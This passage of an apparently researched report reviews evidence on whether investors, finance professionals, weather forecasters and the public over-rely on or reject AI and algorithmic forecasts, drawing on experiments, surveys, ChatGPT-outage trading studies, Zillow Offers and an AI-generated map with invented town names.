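Tests of more confident wording have found smaller effects. In a master's thesis, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Roos (2025) divided 163 participants among five conditions, from no AI advice to a strongly worded AI recommendation. The conditions had only limited direct effects on how appropriately people relied on the advice, though groups of about 33 people are too small to reveal a modest effect. Mikhaylova and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt less confident when a prediction sounded less certain but followed it just as often. Short's students likewise reported more trust when they saw the weather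 data but did not follow the forecast significantly more often. Presentation affects how people feel about a forecast, but there is little evidence that polish alone makes them over-rely on it.

### Shared responsibility

People who make decisions with a machine may feel less responsible for the outcome and so take less care. Fund managers can blame a model for losses if they followed its recommendation, but not if they overrode it.

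Following a bad forecast can be a sensible response to how an employer assigns blame. Suppose an analyst thinks a model's forecast has a 40% chance of being right and their own has a 60% chance. If the employer blames the analyst twice as much for a mistake made by overriding the model as for one made by following it, the expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following the model and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding it. The analyst therefore follows the worse forecast, despite having judged both correctly. Training the analyst to recognise automation bias would not change this decision, because the employer's rule causes it.

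Blame can also discourage people from using a model. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. Shared responsibility therefore has less direct support than the effort of making corrections as a general cause of over-reliance, and its effect probably depends on whom an organisation blames.

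### Rejecting a better forecast

Dietvorst and colleagues gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In each of their five studies, participants either predicted how well business-school students had done, based on their applications, or ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks using the same kinds of data.

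In four of the studies, researchers randomly assigned participants to see practice forecasts from the model, a human, both or neither. Those who saw forecasts also saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether the model's future forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one study it was someone else.

The model was more accurate in every study. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. Yet in all four studies, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across all five, 83% of the participants who saw both forecasts saw the model outperform the human, and they were still generally less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing a human's larger errors did not significantly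 reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

This effect is real, but some people still choose an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the largest study, Dietvorst and colleagues tested 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

Unrealistic expectations may explain part of the reaction. In the same study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and even those who had watched it make errors expected about 15. The model ranked six exactly right. Someone who believes a model is nearly perfect has little reason to check it and is likely to be disappointed by errors they should have expected. The same mistaken belief could lead to over-reliance before the first visible failure and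 under-reliance after it.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Logg and colleagues use the term "algorithm appreciation" for the opposite pattern, in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. After the experiment with the photograph, they tested forecasts of songs' chart positions. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.37 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.21 when they thought it came from other people, although the advice was again identical. When participants predicted how attractive and amusing one person would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

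People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one person, chosen at random from 314, and others that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. The best weight to give the advice is about 0.5 if it comes from one equally accurate person and close to 1 if it is the average of 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they preferred the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

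### When each pattern appears

The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. When they repeated the part of the airline experiment in which participants saw no past results, 88% of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant chose the algorithm, as did 66% of those choosing between an algorithm and themselves. Exposure to errors is the best-supported explanation for the difference, since Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants saw them and found the effect in two kinds of task. This explanation also suggests that people may react differently to forecasts in different fields, because a household learns within a day that tomorrow's weather forecast was wrong, while an investor may wait years to learn the same about a long-term forecast of returns.

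The gap between 88% and 66% shows that people are also attached to their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues found further evidence of this when they paid participants for forecasts that only had to be roughly right. Participants became more confident in their own forecasts and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model did not change.

Giving people some control over the forecast can reduce this resistance. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) ran three studies in which people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, and found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A tight limit on changes keeps any added error small. If the model misses by 10 points on average and the person by 20, someone who can move the model's forecast by up to 2 points will miss by no more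 than 12 on average.

Expertise reduces people's reliance on advice, sometimes even when the advice is good. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation and forecasting tasks to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from humans, while the professionals heavily discounted both kinds. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. But this comparison of accuracy rests on only three events, and for one of them the advice was poor, giving a 12% chance to an event that then happened. Compared with the online workers in many automation-bias studies, experts may be less likely to accept a bad forecast, but they may also reject more good ones.

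Reliance on a forecast also depends on the type of task. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which consumers' reactions to algorithms depended on whether a task was objective or subjective, and on whether they wanted something useful or enjoyable. Logg and colleagues still found algorithm appreciation in predictions about music and romantic attraction, but their participants were predicting a chart position or another person's opinion, not choosing a song or a partner for themselves. In finance, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence that people prefer human fund managers to algorithms for investment decisions with moral undertones. So an investor could accept a model's forecast of a tobacco company's profits but want a person to decide whether the fund should own its shares.

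People also respond differently to the same situation. *In Praise of Computation* asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in a wide range of settings and found them about equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

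## Do investors and finance professionals over-rely on AI forecasts?

### What investors say

On 24 July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers. Some 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output, and 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated.

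In the same survey, 73% of respondents knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check the sources it refers to. Since 38% believed they could invest on AI's output alone, at least 24% (38% + 86% − 100%) must have believed this while also believing they should check its sources. These people would learn little from another warning that AI makes mistakes.

Young Australians are also much more likely to say they would trust AI for money guidance than to use it. ASIC's *Gen Z Financial Behaviours Report 2026* (2026) presents a survey that the Australian financial regulator commissioned for Moneysmart, its consumer guidance service. Of 1,127 respondents aged 18 to 28, 64% said they would trust AI platforms for guidance on managing money, but only 18% used them for it. Twice as many turned to family members or their bank. Among 1,180 older adults, 36% trusted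 AI.

Surveys of people who already invest find more use. Almost half of Australian investors turn to AI for investment advice, according to Chartered Accountants ANZ's *Mum and Dad Investors Turn to AI for Investment Advice* (2025), which surveyed 1,000 people with more than $10,000 invested. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) found a similar share among 2,175 retail investors (people who invest their own money). But they mainly used AI to gather and interpret information, which is different from buying shares because a chatbot forecasts a rise. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) cites a lower figure, 19%, for retail investors across 13 countries who use AI tools to select or change investments.

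People's accounts of how they check AI are also hard to interpret. The 45 people interviewed for DRCF's *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI* (2024), a study for UK regulators, described AI as one step in a longer process and said they checked its output, with methods ranging from a quick web search to a conversation with an expert. Some said they had come to trust AI more over time.

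These surveys don't establish over-reliance, because they don't measure what people do with a particular forecast or how much weight it deserved. Someone who would otherwise follow an influencer's tip may even do better by relying only on a chatbot.

### Advice on share prices

*The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the apparent source of a share-price forecast affects how much people use it. Two groups received identical forecasts, each giving a single price and a range, but the researchers told one group that they came from a human expert and the other that they came from a statistical method. People gave more weight to the forecasts when they believed an expert had made them. Logg and colleagues later found the opposite preference with other tasks, so an "algorithm" label doesn't have the same effect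 everywhere.

*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports two more recent experiments in which people could buy share-price advice from an algorithm, financial experts or their peers, and then decide how far to use it. The purchase rules rewarded participants for stating honestly what the advice was worth to them. They were willing to pay most for the algorithm's advice and relied on it as heavily as on the experts', although its forecasts were no better than the other sources'. Participants' own forecasts improved, but not by enough to cover what they had paid.

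The clearest mistake here was paying more for an algorithm than for an equally accurate expert, although it makes sense to give the two equal weight. An investor who subscribes to an AI share-tipping service could also overpay, and so lose money even while using the tips sensibly.

An earlier experiment from the same research group comes closer to a direct test of over-reliance because it varied the quality of the advice. *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2021) gave participants share-price forecasts from either a good or a poor algorithm and let them set their own final forecasts. Average reliance on the two algorithms did not differ significantly.

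A good algorithm's forecast deserves more weight than a poor one's. Suppose an investor's typical error is twice the good algorithm's and half the poor one's. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the best weights are 0.8 for the good algorithm's forecast and 0.2 for the poor one's, with the rest going to the investor's own forecast in each case. An investor who gives both algorithms a weight of 0.5 relies too little on the good one and too much on the poor one. A study that averaged the two cases would find no error, because the two mistakes cancel out. Whether the investor is to blame depends on whether they could have told the algorithms apart.

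Experience did not solve this problem. Tse and colleagues found that experienced participants relied less on the algorithm than inexperienced ones, regardless of its quality. This protects them from a poor algorithm but also means they benefit less from a good one.

### Two pension portfolios

Many investment decisions have no single correct answer, so Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied how AI recommendations change the way people divide a pension between investments. They recruited 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who chose the investments in their workplace pensions and bore the risk themselves.

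Each participant first divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risk. The researchers then showed them one of two AI-generated portfolios, chosen at random, and let them revise. Both portfolios came from OpenAI models working from the same table, GPT-4 Turbo for one and GPT-4o for the other, but they differed sharply:

| Risk grade of products | Aggressive portfolio | Conservative portfolio |
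|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% |
| Moderate | 20% | 20% |
| Moderately high | 0% | 20% |
| High | 30% | 10% |
| Very high | 30% | 10% |

The aggressive portfolio had an expected annual return 3.12 percentage points higher and volatility 6.26 points higher. Participants knew an AI had made the recommendation but not which model. They could earn a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (at most about 20 US dollars), depending on how their portfolio performed in a simulation that ran until they reached age 60.

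To measure the effect, the researchers placed every portfolio on a line with the conservative recommendation at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. The gap between the two groups' average positions would have been about 0 if everyone had ignored the advice and 1 if everyone had copied it. The actual gap was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.43. About four in five participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half the distance.

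This is strong evidence that the advice changed what people chose, because the recommended portfolios were assigned at random. It is weaker evidence of over-reliance, because neither recommendation was clearly wrong. The aggressive portfolio offered slightly less return per unit of risk than the other if the products' returns were independent, but more if they were modestly correlated. A participant who saw one plausible portfolio and moved halfway towards it could have been acting reasonably.

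Pension savers have reason to worry about how arbitrary the recommendation was. The researchers sent each model the identical request 100 times. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common portfolio in only 32 of the 100 answers and GPT-4o in only 16, and these were the portfolios that participants saw. A saver who asks once can't see how much the answers vary. Asking several times takes little effort and would reveal the spread, much as an ensemble does for weather forecasts.

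Some participants may have discounted the advice because they overrated their own portfolios. The researchers found that 27% believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but they calculated that this was true of only 3%. Those who were mistaken changed their portfolios as much as others did, but moved less towards the AI's recommendation. The researchers asked about beliefs only after the decision, so some participants may have formed theirs to justify it.

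Choi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's, but adjusted the weights only slightly according to which was more informative. This agrees with the result for good and poor share-price algorithms. In both cases, people mainly struggled to judge how good the advice was.

### Liking the worse adviser

A pleasant conversation may make that harder. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory study in which 64 people each played an investor described in a short text, such as one who wanted steady dividends from well-established companies. A chatbot asked about the investor's preferences and then discussed several companies, one at a time. Participants rated each company as an investment, and the researchers compared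 the resulting ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores.

Some participants compared an extroverted version of the chatbot with a conscientious one. They preferred the extroverted version and reported greater satisfaction and emotional trust, although it gave worse advice. More generally, users seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. When the chatbot misunderstood what participants wanted, it had little effect or even steered them towards unsuitable shares.

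The last finding comes closest to over-reliance, because participants could have compared the company with the investor's description. However, the study was small and nobody was investing their own savings. People may examine advice about a real pension more closely than advice to a character. The satisfaction result is more directly useful, because a firm that judges its AI adviser by customer ratings could choose the version that gives worse advice.

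Investors can easily catch some errors in chatbot forecasts if they look. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested share recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity, using simple prompts, structured prompts and prompts that told the model to reason in steps. The models repeatedly misunderstood financial concepts and relied on outdated or invented information. Anyone can check an old profit figure against the company's latest filing, but recognising a misunderstood concept takes some knowledge of finance.

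The models could outperform the market when guided and supervised, and their recommendations were more accurate when based on official filings. Over-reliance is therefore most likely among people who ask a simple question and act on the reply, without the filings or the knowledge to supervise the model. Experienced users may have good reason to rely more on the same chatbot.

### When ChatGPT stops working

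Experiments show what people do with small sums in artificial tasks. To study real trading, researchers have used ChatGPT outages, which cut off investors' access unpredictably. If trading changes during an outage, some investors were probably using ChatGPT to trade.

Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, a university in Singapore. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), two of whose three authors work at SMU, found that the drop was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage. It was also larger for companies with more shares held by institutions that trade frequently, which suggests that professionals were among the users.

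A fall in trading volume during ChatGPT outages shows that investors depend on the tool, but that may be harmless. They might have been using it to summarise announcements before making up their own minds. Cheng and colleagues found that individual trades moved prices less during outages, and that over the long run AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative about companies. Both findings suggest that these investors were trading on real information.

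Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, examined retail trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. For each of 2,340 shares, she compared five-minute periods during an outage with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. Retail trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages, and the number of retail trades fell by 6.3%.

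Share prices also moved together less during ChatGPT outages. A single common pattern accounted for 11.4% of the movement in shares' five-minute returns across the market, compared with 17% when ChatGPT was available. The researcher attributes this to investors getting similar answers from the same chatbot and so forming similar beliefs.

Shared beliefs matter because independent errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 10,000 investors each misjudge a share's value by a typical 10 dollars. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average estimate is only 10 cents. If they all adopt the same forecast, and it has a typical error of 10 dollars, their average estimate does too. The market as a whole would then be less accurate, even if each investor relied on the forecast reasonably given what they knew.

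The study then tests whether the similar trades were mistakes. If investors trade on real information, the price should move in the direction of their trades and stay there, whereas after an overreaction it should return. On days when ChatGPT was working, prices fell in the 15 minutes after heavy retail selling and recovered over the next three to five days. This pattern was weaker during outages.

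The evidence for overreaction is suggestive at best. The difference between outages and ordinary times was significant only at the 10% level for each period in which it appeared. The pattern of overreaction did not appear for buying. Prices kept rising after heavy retail buying in ordinary times, and returns over the next three days were significantly worse when ChatGPT was down. On that measure, access to the chatbot may have helped buyers.

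Xiaoxue He also acknowledges that she had no data on individual accounts or on what investors asked ChatGPT, so she can't identify anyone who received a forecast and followed it. Some investors may have switched to another chatbot during an outage, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect.

Automated trading hides another kind of dependence on AI. *AIDA* (2026) combines a register of 5,868 AI service outages with records of trades by bots on two blockchains, public networks on which programs can trade digital assets. During OpenAI outages, the number of new programs that operators put into use on one of the networks, Base, fell to 76% of its usual level (uncertainty range 59% to 99%). Bots already in use kept trading as before. Because an outage mainly shows how much people need an AI system at that moment, this kind of test can miss reliance on trading programs that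 AI helped to write months earlier and that nobody is still reviewing.

### Analysts and fund managers

Professionals have more knowledge, and usually more data, to check a forecast against. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang, 2024) compared human analysts with an AI analyst that learned from company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. The AI predicted share returns better than most of the humans did. The humans did better when a forecast depended on knowledge of a particular institution, as with companies that were in financial distress or whose value lay mostly in intangible assets. Combining the human and AI forecasts improved accuracy and greatly reduced extreme errors.

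That result gives analysts a reason to rely on an AI forecast more for some companies than for others, but it doesn't show that they do. The researchers combined the forecasts statistically, while an analyst has to decide which one to believe, and may defer to the AI about a distressed company that the analyst understands better than the AI does.

*Generative AI and Asset Management* examines actual use in investment funds, comparing changes in returns at hedge funds that adopted generative AI with changes at those that did not. The adopters earned 2–4% more a year after adjusting for risk. Other kinds of fund gained nothing from adoption. The study attributes the hedge funds' advantage to their staff's AI skills and to ChatGPT's strength in analysing information about individual companies.

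Hedge funds that avoided AI may therefore have been under-relying on it. But funds chose whether to adopt it, and those with skilled staff may have improved for other reasons at the same time. Managers at the funds that didn't benefit might have followed bad forecasts, ignored good ones or used AI for work that doesn't affect returns. Annual returns don't show which of these happened, so they can't establish whether any manager over-relied on a particular forecast.

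### Zillow Offers

The best-known loss from a business built on automated price forecasts was at Zillow, a US property company. In November 2021 it announced that it would close Zillow Offers, which bought homes, made light repairs and resold them. Each purchase depended on a forecast of the home's sale price several months later. Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about 304 million dollars in the third quarter of 2021 because it had paid more for homes than it then expected to sell them for. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

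Zillow's loss doesn't by itself show blind faith in an algorithm, though people often tell the story that way. House prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic, and a forecast that was reasonable in spring could be badly wrong by autumn. Zillow was also expanding its purchases quickly. A company that wants to grow may bid high even if its managers doubt the forecast, which would be a mistake of strategy. The most useful evidence of over-trust would be the resale prices of earlier purchases, when managers saw them, and whether staff could then lower the offers.

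When a company buys homes, its forecasting errors also cost more than an accuracy figure suggests. Suppose every home in a town will sell for 300,000 dollars, and the model's forecast is equally likely to be 15,000 too high or 15,000 too low, so its average error is zero. If the company offers the forecast price and owners know what their homes are worth, only those offered 315,000 will accept. The company then loses 15,000 on every home it buys, before repairs and fees. Managers who trusted the model because its errors balanced out would be using the wrong test, even if they had measured its accuracy correctly.

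A share trader faces a milder version of the same problem when the other party knows more. In both markets, a firm has to check the forecasts it acted on separately from its model's forecasts as a whole.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

For retail investors, rejecting sound advice can cost as much as following bad advice. Powdthavee tested seven language models on twelve legitimate, risky or fraudulent investment opportunities in 3,360 advisory conversations, including some in which the investor had already been persuaded that a fraudulent opportunity was a good one. The models did better than a comparison group of 1,201 people at detecting fraud and at resisting pressure from such investors. The experiment did not test whether anyone would follow the advice. But an investor who has fallen for a fraud and dismisses a chatbot's warning because "AI makes mistakes" could lose everything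 they put in.

Research on robo-advice, an older form of automated advice in which software builds or manages a client's portfolio, offers similar evidence. Rossi and Utkus, cited by Choi and colleagues, found that robo-advice improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns, and that investors with the least diversified portfolios gained the most. Choi and colleagues also cite work finding that the people who might benefit most from financial guidance are often the least likely to obtain or follow it.

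There is strong evidence that AI advice influences retail investors, moderate evidence that they judge its quality poorly, and weak evidence that they follow it too far on average. In the pension experiment, most people moved only part of the way toward the advice, and a general tendency to stick too closely to one's own first estimate would make people under-rely on good advice. Over-reliance is most likely among people who can't tell a poor adviser from a good one, but the surveys can't show how many of them act on what they are told.

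The evidence on professionals is thinner and consists mainly of fund returns and market-wide trading, both of which suggest that skilled users gain from AI. A direct test would give working analysts a mix of sound and faulty AI forecasts, with enough information to tell them apart, and record which ones they changed. Until researchers run such tests on a reasonable scale, the hedge funds' gains and Zillow's losses cannot settle whether professionals over-rely on AI forecasts.

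## Do weather forecasters and the people they serve over-rely on AI forecasts?

Professional forecasters compare several models with observations before deciding what to issue, while the public usually sees only the finished forecast. The two groups therefore have different chances to catch an error, and the evidence about them comes from different kinds of study.

### Snellman's warning

In 1977 Leonard Snellman, a senior scientist at the US National Weather Service, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* that forecasters were giving up their own analysis and passing on what the computer produced. He called this "meteorological cancer". Computer guidance then came from physics-based models and statistical formulas, so the worry is much older than AI weather models.

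If a model predicts tomorrow's temperature better than a forecaster can, the forecaster is right to use its figure unchanged. But a forecaster who does this every day gets little practice at the analysis they will need when the model fails.

### What forecasters look for in guidance

The best evidence on how forecasters judge AI guidance comes from interviews. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters between October 2021 and May 2022, typically for an hour and a half. Each forecaster examined one of two experimental AI products that were new to them. One gave the probability of hail at least an inch across, and the other the probability that a storm would be a supercell (a rotating storm that can bring large hail), part of a line of storms, or disorganised.

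Before the interview, the forecasters rated 20 features of guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary. At least half said it was essential, both in training and on shift, to know how often the guidance is right, how it compares with other guidance and how it fails. At least half also wanted to compare it with observations. A person needs these features to decide when to follow or reject a forecast.

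The forecasters then read a short introduction to the product and rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 10. The ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three declined to give one because they knew too little. After that, they read more about the product and said how each piece of information affected their trust. Figures on how well its past forecasts had matched the weather raised trust for 14 of the 16. A description of the AI technique raised it for 13, and information about the developers for 11.

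The accuracy figures are a good reason to trust a product. The name of the technique is a much weaker reason, since the same technique can produce good and bad forecasts. Knowing who developed the product is somewhat more useful, because some forecasters were reassured to find people with forecasting experience on the team. But it can't show whether the product works.

Nine forecasters saw the storm-type product, which its developers had trained on the output of one physics-based model and then applied to the output of another. When they learned this, two forecasters trusted the product less, three did not change their minds and four trusted it more. Some of the four knew the second model well and thought the product had put storms in sensible places. That is some evidence that the product could cope with unfamiliar input, but a record of accuracy with the second model would be much stronger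 evidence.

Forecasters also trusted guidance more when it matched their own understanding of how storms behave. This is a good way to catch absurd output, but someone who accepts guidance only when it agrees with them gains nothing from it. Suppose a forecaster choosing between two storm types is right 70% of the time and an AI product is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They will disagree in 38% of cases, and the product will be right in 63% of those, but a forecaster who always sides with their own view will still be right only 70% of the time.

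Several forecasters said they needed to use a product themselves before they believed in it, and one spoke of trying it a couple of times. Two successes are weak evidence, because a product that is right 80% of the time will pass two trials 64% of the time, and one that is right only 60% of the time will still pass both 36% of the time. Longer experience is more useful. One forecaster described building up a mental library of which models do best in which kinds of weather, and people need that knowledge to tell good advice from bad.

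Other habits could lead to over-reliance. One forecaster at first wanted to know what went into a model but thought this mattered less once they trusted it. Another said they would "latch on" to a model that performed well. Forecasters also said that they had far more information than they had time to review, especially during severe weather, so they had to choose what to look at. They are therefore likely to have the least time to check a forecast during severe weather, when a bad one would do the most harm.

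### What forecasters expect from AI

The same 16 people make up more than half the sample in a larger study, *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024), which added 13 forecasters who discussed guidance for coastal fog between December 2022 and July 2023. Agreement between the two studies is therefore not independent confirmation.

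None of the 29 people interviewed opposed the use of AI in forecasting, although opponents may have declined the interview or kept quiet. The researchers did not tell 12 of them that the product was AI until near the end. When these 12 found out, none thought less of it, and some were more enthusiastic. One said they would probably assume that a product with machine learning was better than one without it, but admitted that this was probably the wrong way to think. Others said it made no difference as long as the product performed well.

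Some forecasters had mistaken beliefs that could lead them to trust AI too much. Several expected AI guidance to keep learning from its errors, but developers usually train a model once and may retrain it from time to time. A forecaster who saw a model miss dense fog in March might assume that the problem had been corrected by April, and so stop allowing for it. Another forecaster praised AI for being free of human bias, but the storm-type product learned from images that people had labelled by hand, and some forecasters pointed out that experts often disagree about those labels.

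The forecasters raised the risk of over-reliance. One feared that people would grow to trust these tools and use them in conditions unlike those in the training data. This forecaster preferred physics-based models for extremes, because an AI model might have learned from only one such event in a given county. That precaution was sensible and fits the evidence on violent storms. But newer AI ensembles have done better than a leading physics-based ensemble in several tests of record heat, so a forecaster who preferred physics-based models for every extreme would now sometimes reject the better forecast.

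Many of the forecasters also expected AI to change their jobs. One thought that within a decade or two forecasters would be "translators of science", spending more time with partners such as the Coast Guard and less time studying guidance. That shift could help people act on warnings, but it would also bring forecasters closer to the role Snellman feared.

Wirz and colleagues finished their interviews in July 2023, before weather services had put global AI weather models such as AICON into full operation. NOAA, the National Weather Service's parent agency, did not announce its suite of such models until December 2025. Some interviewees had used simpler AI products at work, but others knew AI only from experiments, articles or conferences. Forecasters interviewed later had more hands-on experience and more reservations.

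The interviews recorded what forecasters think, and a forecaster who worries about over-reliance can still rely too much on AI during a busy shift. The German forecasters who noticed AICON's weakness with strong winds were evaluating a new model at the time, and people look harder for faults when that is their job. There is still little public evidence on how often forecasters at hurricane centres, severe-storm centres or national weather services follow AI guidance when they have good reason to reject it.

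### A map with invented towns

An obvious AI error can get past a weather office. On 3 January 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie in Idaho. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed weaker gusts at "Whata Bod". Neither place exists, and several other names were also wrong.

Mellen (2026) reports in the Washington Post article *'Whata Bod'* that the agency confirmed the office had used AI to create the base map. The office deleted the post on Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. According to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*, the replacement map also seemed to be AI-generated, though it had fewer errors.

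Gizmodo's headline is misleading, because the agency blamed AI for the map, not for the wind forecast shown on it. The incident is therefore not evidence about the accuracy of AI weather models. It does show that the office failed to make an easy check, since someone with no knowledge of meteorology could have spotted the mistake by looking at an ordinary map of the area.

Staff may have missed the invented place names because their usual mapping software never makes names up, so even a forecaster who would question a strange wind speed would have little reason to check them. Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher whom Mellen interviewed, argues that people who haven't been trained in what to look for won't realise they are making a mistake. Training forecasters to question AI weather models would not have prevented this error unless it also covered the graphics.

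The agency has a rigorous process for testing new products before it adopts them, according to John Sokich, who worked there for 45 years. Its policy is to label experimental products, but the Missoula map had no label, which Sokich thought was an oversight. At the time, the agency didn't commonly use AI for public-facing content, but didn't prohibit it. The agency had lost hundreds of employees in the previous year, though Mellen doesn't report that a lack of staff caused the error.

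One map is not enough to tell how often offices skip such checks. In November 2025, the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, posted a forecast with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, but the agency did not confirm that AI had made it. The public doesn't hear about the faulty maps that staff catch, so nobody outside the agency can calculate what share gets published.

### Closing a school for snow

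The most direct evidence on users comes from Short's two snowfall experiments, because they recorded decisions as well as opinions. The first had 208 participants and the second 163, all students who took part for course credit. The analysis excluded those who were right no more than half the time, leaving 202 in the first and 161 in the second.

Each student made 20 decisions about whether to close a school, in two sets of ten. In one set they saw only a snowfall forecast from a made-up weather service, and in the other they also saw symbols for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map showing whether the wind was carrying the storm towards the school. The forecasts pointed to the right decision 70% of the time for some students and 90% of the time for the rest. After each decision, the students learned how much snow had fallen and whether the forecast had been a good guide.

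The weather data matched the forecast in the first experiment but the snow that actually fell in the second, and this changed the effect of showing the data:

| Effect of adding weather data | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before each decision | Rose | Rose |
| Overall trust after ten decisions | No clear change | Rose, mainly with 70% forecasts |
| How often students followed the forecast | No clear change | Fell |
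| Accuracy of decisions | Fell | No clear change |

In the second experiment, the data made students trust the forecasts more but follow them less. Short suggests the students may have come to trust the data more and the forecast itself less.

Students in the second experiment followed forecasts that were 70% accurate about 82% of the time, and their decisions were no more accurate than the forecasts alone. But they had some ability to spot wrong forecasts. In 100 decisions, they would reject about 18 forecasts. If they were still right 70 times, they must have corrected nine wrong forecasts and rejected nine correct ones, so half of their rejections were right. Random rejections would have been right only 30% of the time.

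In the second experiment too, students who saw the 90% forecasts did worse than the forecasts alone, with or without the data. One reason may be that they underestimated the forecasts' accuracy. The forecasts were wrong 10% of the time, but these students' average guess was 16% in the first experiment and 18% in the second. Students who saw the 70% forecasts guessed about right. Yet students' average rating of their general trust in weather forecasts was about "quite a bit" in both experiments.

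The fall in accuracy in the first experiment may have come mostly from differences in the forecasts rather than from the weather data. The sets with and without data used different forecasts, and students were more likely to reject a forecast close to six inches, the depth at which the school had to close. With the 90% forecasts, a student who kept the school open whenever the forecast was exactly six inches, and followed every other forecast, would have made nine correct decisions out of ten without data but only seven with it. With the 70% forecasts, the scores would have been eight and seven.

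Differences between the sets could therefore explain some or all of the fall in accuracy. The second experiment used nearly the same design, so the data may have helped students in that experiment even though accuracy did not change.

Most students preferred forecasts that came with data, whether or not the data helped them (78% in the first experiment and 84% in the second). More than half in each experiment also thought these forecasts were more accurate, although both kinds were equally accurate. That users like such data is therefore a poor reason for a weather service to add it.

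These results come from a master's thesis and may not apply to people who make such decisions for a living. Nobody told the students that two signs of heavy snow meant four to six inches and three signs meant six to eight, and some found the data confusing. The made-up services did not present their forecasts as the work of AI, so the experiments tested trust in automated forecasts generally.

Real school heads also have more to consider than whether snowfall will exceed a fixed threshold. Under the cost-loss rule, a head who fears a bus crash may reasonably close the school when five inches are forecast, but in the experiments that decision would have counted as rejecting the forecast.

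### Public confidence in AI weather forecasts

In August 2026 the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, published a survey of more than 6,000 adults. About 80% said they would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, but only about 40% said the same of possible AI forecasts, according to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* reports that 11% were "very confident" in machine-learning forecasts, compared with 30% in established methods.

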